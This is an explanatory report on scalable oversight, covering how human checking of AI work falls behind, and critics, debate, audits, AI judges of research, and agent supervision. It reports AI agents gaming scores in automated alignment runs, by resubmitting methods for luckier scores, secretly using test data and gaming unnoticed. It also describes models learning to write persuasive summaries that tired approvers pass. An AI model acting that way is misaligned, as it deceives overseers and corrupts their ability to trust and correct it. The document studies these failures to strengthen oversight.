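Software is an unusually favourable place to let output grow faster than human review. Automated tests can do much of the checking, engineers can undo many bad changes quickly, and companies can see from their records which changes nobody reviewed. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields, since software is the most advanced use of generative AI so far.

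Even some software work lacks these advantages. Xu and colleagues note that in January 2026 the developers of cURL, a program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after a surge of low-quality AI-generated ones. A person has to investigate such a report to find out whether the flaw is real, so reviewing it is more like reviewing a legal complaint than a code change that comes with tests.

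Other fields are more likely to face the same problem if faster drafting gives reviewers more to check. A hospital does not get more patients because AI drafts its X-ray reports, so the number of reports could stay the same, and doctors could use some of the time they save for checking. Courts and journals are more exposed because lawyers can file more motions and researchers can submit more papers.

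Academic reviewing has already had to handle more submissions. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, Gan found that papers submitted since 2021 received about four reviews each, so the number of reviews kept pace with submissions. But after 2022 reviews became shorter and reviewers less confident. This resembles the software company, where people reviewed more items in less depth. AI may not be the cause, since a growing conference also has to recruit less experienced reviewers.

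A missed error can also do more lasting harm in medicine and law. An engineer may remove a faulty change the same day, but a doctor can't recover the months a patient lost to a missed tumour, and by the time a lawyer withdraws a false citation, the court has already seen it. A flat revert rate in software therefore gives hospitals and law firms little reason to review less.

A shortage of reviewers would also be harder to see where a doctor or lawyer must approve every document. The software company's records showed that 32% of changes had no human review. A law firm with the same shortage could still have a partner's signature on every brief, even if partners were reading less and less of each one.

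## What the cost of checking means for scalable oversight

A law partner who signs briefs without reading them puts the firm's clients at risk. AI developers also rely on people to judge work they may not have time to examine, and a mistaken judgement can affect everyone who uses the model. Scalable oversight methods aim to keep human judgement of AI work accurate as the work grows in amount and difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes scalable oversight as the problem of rewarding the right behaviour even when it is "beyond humans' ability to efficiently judge".

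People first judge a model's answers during training, when they compare them. A second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers use its predictions to train the first model on far more answers than anyone could read. Before release, experts decide what a model should be able to do and whether it can do it. For long scientific tasks, AISI has experts write grading guidance in advance, so that software can score any number of answers. In one version, another AI model checks each answer for inconsistencies. Once a model is in use, the people who work with it approve, correct or reject what it does.

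### Why unaided checking may fall behind

All of these uses depend on people telling good output from bad, which they can do only as accurately as their time and attention allow. Meanwhile, AI systems are producing more work, and more difficult work. Proponents of scalable oversight therefore argue that people who check without help will fail to keep up.

One reply is that a proof checker or a good set of tests can sometimes judge the output instead of a person. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) suggests giving AI agents the research tasks whose results are numbers anyone can verify, such as how well a model resists attempts to make it misbehave. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, but only once per task instead of once per output.

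A bolder version of the reply is that better training will make models trustworthy enough to need no supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* objects that such training often relies on people's approval, and a tired user may approve any plan that reads well. If developers train on that approval as a sign of success, the model learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next user less likely to look closely. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and does not measure it. Developers can weaken the loop by comparing approvals with careful audits, but the audits still require people who can judge the work.

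Random mistakes by individual raters can do little harm because they cancel out. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of preferring the better of two answers, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But majority voting amplifies mistakes that raters share. If confident prose misleads people so often that each rater has only a 40% chance of preferring the better answer, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, and a model trained on those verdicts would learn to sound confident.

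More output does not necessarily require more checking either. If 5% of a model's reports are faulty and people audit 400 at random, they will estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points, whether the model wrote 10,000 reports or 10 million. Pollsters likewise need no bigger a sample for a large country than for a small one.

But an audit measures errors without stopping most of them. In this example, auditors find about 20 faulty reports in either case, which leaves about 480 in circulation in the first case and almost 500,000 in the second. Developers can use the results to retrain or withdraw the model, which helps later users if the fault is common. If a fault appears in only one report in 10,000, auditors need to check about 30,000 randomly chosen reports to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They also have to recognise the errors they see. If they catch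 only 60% of them, a true error rate of 5% will look like 3%, and a larger sample will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

The difficulty of the work is therefore a bigger problem for auditors than the amount. At an hour each, 400 audits take one person ten working weeks. If more complex work raises that to ten hours each, the same sample takes nearly two years. Harder work is not always harder to check. For example, a computer can check a formal proof of the four color theorem, but few kinds of work have a standard that exact. The argument is most convincing for work that is long, hard to specify and able to do harm before an audit finds the fault.

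Firms could also pay for more checking. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert some of their computing power to tasks that only look like success. In this model, more spending on verification does not always make people better off. When all firms verify more, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly restores the agents' incentive to divert. However, moving some money from AI capacity to verification can make people better off. This theoretical result from a simple economy is a reason to consider what firms give up to pay for checking, but it does not establish how much checking they should buy.

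### Critics, debate and smaller pieces

A critic is an AI model that points out faults in another model's output. The person checking the output judges whether each criticism is right instead of searching the whole output for errors. This should be quicker if the critic identifies the exact sentence and the evidence against it.

Early results were encouraging. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic partly on code in which people had planted bugs. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with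 fewer false alarms.

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge can concentrate on the points in dispute. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

Researchers tested debate with questions about stories that the judges could not read. When Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters in 2023, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong one. When Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks with weaker language models as judges. Debate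 did better than a single adviser. It also did clearly better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but on other tasks the results of that comparison were mixed.

When a judge hasn't read a story, a debater can quote the decisive sentence and the judge will understand it. But a layperson judging a dispute between two mathematicians may have the whole proof and still be unable to follow the decisive step.

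In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied what happens when the overseer is less capable than the system. They had AI models of different strengths play four oversight games, and compared the models' general ability using Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players. When the system was rated 400 points above the overseer, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate, but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games, one of which involved finding a hidden flaw in code. The games are simple and no people took part, so the percentages are not forecasts, but they suggest that the choice of oversight method can matter a great deal.

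Breaking work into parts can also make it easier to judge. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used a model that summarised short passages of a book and then combined the summaries, so people could rate each step without reading the whole book. The executive assistant can similarly compare each of the sixty details in her report with its source. Neither method works as well for faults that can't be found in any single part, such as two sections that contradict each other or an important objection that no section mentions.

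Long arguments are also hard to check. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that they are all right is only about 37%, yet a judge who examines any one step will almost always find it sound. In a debate, one side could present such an argument, and the other might know that it contains a mistake but be unable to find it. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in 2025 that reduces this problem in theory. Their proof assumes that small errors in the parts don't change the answer too much, which may not hold for, say, a legal argument that depends on one clause.

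### Combining a critic with a person

How much a critic helps depends on how the office uses it. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 reports are faulty. The critic misses 10% of the faulty reports and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. A person misses 30% of the faulty reports and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Their mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement | Reports the person reads | Faulty reports that get through | Sound reports stopped |
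|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1,000 | 30 | 45 |
| Critic alone | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Both check everything, and either can stop a report | 1,000 | 3 | 131 |
| Person checks only what the critic flags | 180 | 37 | 5 |

When the person and the critic both check everything, an error gets through only if both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the time. When the person checks only the reports the critic flags, both have to catch the error, which happens 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time, so 37% of errors get through. This cuts the person's reading by 82%, but more errors get through than if the person had worked alone.

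The last arrangement also lets through far more errors than the critic alone, so the person's contribution is to clear sound reports that the critic wrongly flagged. McAleese and colleagues similarly found that people working with their critic mainly removed its false alarms. The comparison slightly understates the critic's value, because a good comment should make an error easier to recognise. If the person confirmed 95% of the real errors the critic flagged, the share of errors that got through would fall from 37% to about 15%. It could not fall below 10%, because the person doesn't see the errors the critic misses.

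The 3% figure assumes that the critic and the person miss errors independently. The share of errors that gets past both is 10% multiplied by the share of the critic's misses that the person also misses. If the critic tends to miss the subtlest errors, the person might miss 80% of those, and 8% of all errors would get through. At worst, the person misses every error the critic missed, so 10% get through and reading all 1,000 reports catches nothing new.

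A second AI model may miss many of the same errors as the first. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Adding a third and fourth AI critic may therefore help much less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Human reviewers probably share fewer of a model's blind spots than another model does, but a false claim that appears in every easily available source could still fool every reviewer.

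People may also become complacent towards the critic. Experiments with older automation give good reason to expect this. In Skitka's flight simulation, students with an aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one. Suppose the critic misses 10% of errors. If its silence made the person miss 70% of those errors instead of 30%, then 7% of all errors would get through both checks instead of 3%.

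The rarity of faults among the reports the critic doesn't flag would make this worse. In the example, about half of the flagged reports are faulty, but only 10 of the other 820 are. Someone reading those 820 would find almost nothing for hours, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The office could hide the critic's verdict until the person has finished reading. This would keep the two checks more independent, but it would give up the time the critic was supposed to save. A less time-consuming compromise is to read everything the critic flags and fully check a small random sample of the rest, which at least gives an estimate of how much the critic misses.

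### How well AI judges research

AI developers hope to use AI agents for safety research, and someone has to decide which of the agents' ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can make that choice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model gets a pair right if it prefers the same proposal as the researcher.

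The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other models scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank them reliably. Newer models have not done better. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a November rerun in which two other newer models scored near chance.

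The human figure of 77% describes only cases that a researcher found clear. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other just 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used scores from after the discussion and kept only those the researcher felt strongly confident about. They then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Even the experts might do little better than chance on an ordinary pair.

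In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their answers but the models had not. One author accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader estimated that each researcher spent only about ten minutes on a proposal. People given a day might agree more or find deeper reasons to disagree.

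Some of the models' mistakes came from applying the wrong standard. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and models often focused on how well it did so, even though the instructions told the judges not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. A developer could fix this fault, but only after finding it by comparing the models with people.

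*LigBench* (2026) found more agreement. It compared a language model's choices with those of PhD-level AI researchers on 100 random pairs of research ideas and reported strong consistency, especially about which idea would contribute more. The two tests used different ideas and instructions, so they do not directly contradict each other. But an office that wants an AI judge should test it on the office's own kind of work, because a good result on one set of proposals may not carry over to another.

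The results look very different when experiments can settle who was right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight fixed problems in AI research, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempt to reach the same score (a ratio of 2.3, confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The experiments' results determined the score, so nobody had to judge whether the experiments seemed wise. The models did not have to choose which problems were worth solving, though, and that choice is closer to what TASTE measures.

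Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, also used a measurable goal. They asked agents to mitigate ten known faults in small AI models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

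A method's score was the geometric mean, across three to five tests, of the share of the gap to perfect performance it closed. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, an ordinary average would give it 53%, but the geometric mean would give it zero. This made it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting one weak test. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test hidden from the agents. The leading methods improved performance on the hidden test for all ten faults.

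The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. This is weak evidence of who has better ideas, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents could revise theirs many times. The result is more informative about oversight, because the agents proposed over 1,600 methods and the people who ran the study did not have to judge each one. They put their effort into choosing the tests and confirming that the tests measured the right thing.

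People still had to check how the agents got their scores. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored, such as resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score, or secretly using test data. One critic read each method's code before it ran, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. The 2.4% includes only what the monitoring caught. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes another project in which a researcher who knew the task well failed to notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the score.

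Researchers can turn scalable oversight into a measurable task, within limits. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise a system more capable than themselves. A score of 1 meant the strong model did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. But the researchers could calculate that score only because they had the correct answers, which people who needed the method would not have.

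Success on measurable tasks is weak evidence that agents can take over the rest of safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents could convince researchers that a dangerous system is safe without intending to deceive them, because the agents' research might contain mistakes that people are bad at spotting. TASTE's results make this worry more credible because the experts who would have to spot such mistakes agreed on little until they had talked, and the models that might help them did worse.

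### Supervising agents at work

Most people who oversee AI are users with a task to finish. The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives an unusually detailed picture of where their checks fail. The agent's code sometimes contained a silent defect, which passed the tests that participants had to run. The researchers had told everyone that these tests covered only basic functions. They then traced what happened in each of the 71 cases:

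| Stage | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| The code contained a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant checked beyond the required tests | 65 |
| The check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so they would have looked like conscientious supervisors to a manager watching them. But in 23 cases the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.

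In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who only reran the example could easily miss this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to ask what could go wrong with this program.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programming skill was a better guide. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, which suggests that practice at delegating does not replace knowledge of the work. This is a problem if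 agents let people produce code that they could not have written themselves.

Participants improved from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier programs had failed. Their checks were more relevant and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. Part of the gain may have come from practice or from suspecting that the researchers had set traps. The result is still hopeful because it suggests that feedback can improve what people look for.

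Dissanayake and colleagues propose that software should show what a passed test establishes, point out requirements that no test covers, and help users design tests for them. They have not tried these ideas, but each addresses a stage where many participants failed. In the billing task, telling participants that no test included a refund would have been far more useful than reminding them to be careful.

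Frequent requests are another problem. Many agents ask for permission as they work, and users who have approved dozens of harmless actions stop reading the requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls this approval fatigue. It recommends deciding in advance which actions an agent may take without approval, and letting users review a complete piece of work instead of each step.

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, three of which the user should refuse. If rules can safely approve 90 of the harmless ones, the user sees only ten requests, including the three bad ones. The user has more time for each, and the bad ones are no longer rare. But a rule might wrongly allow one of the three, and then nobody would look at it. Reviewing work in batches has a similar limit. It works for changes the user can undo, but it comes too late for an email the agent has already sent.

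The paper also recommends that the person who approves an action should not benefit from its approval. This is difficult when the overseer is the user, who wants the task finished. Employers can at least avoid adding to the problem by not judging reviewers on how much they approve. The paper also suggests planting known errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. It argues for combining several of these measures but does not test the combination, and each measure takes some of the time that the agent was meant to save.

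### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act already requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. It would not normally apply to the assistant's drafting tool, but it could if her office used AI to rank job applicants.

The article requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

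- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

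The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's member states and Parliament provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

The list is sensible, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that such rules rarely address whether people can do all this at every decision. The duty concerning automation bias is an example, because learning about the problem did not help Skitka's students notice events that their aid had failed to flag. A company could tell its overseers about automation bias and give them a stop button, and they might still not notice when to press it. Regulators would learn more by asking how many planted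 errors the overseers catch.

Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, 1% will get past both. If the second person can see that the first has agreed, the figure could be much closer to 10%.
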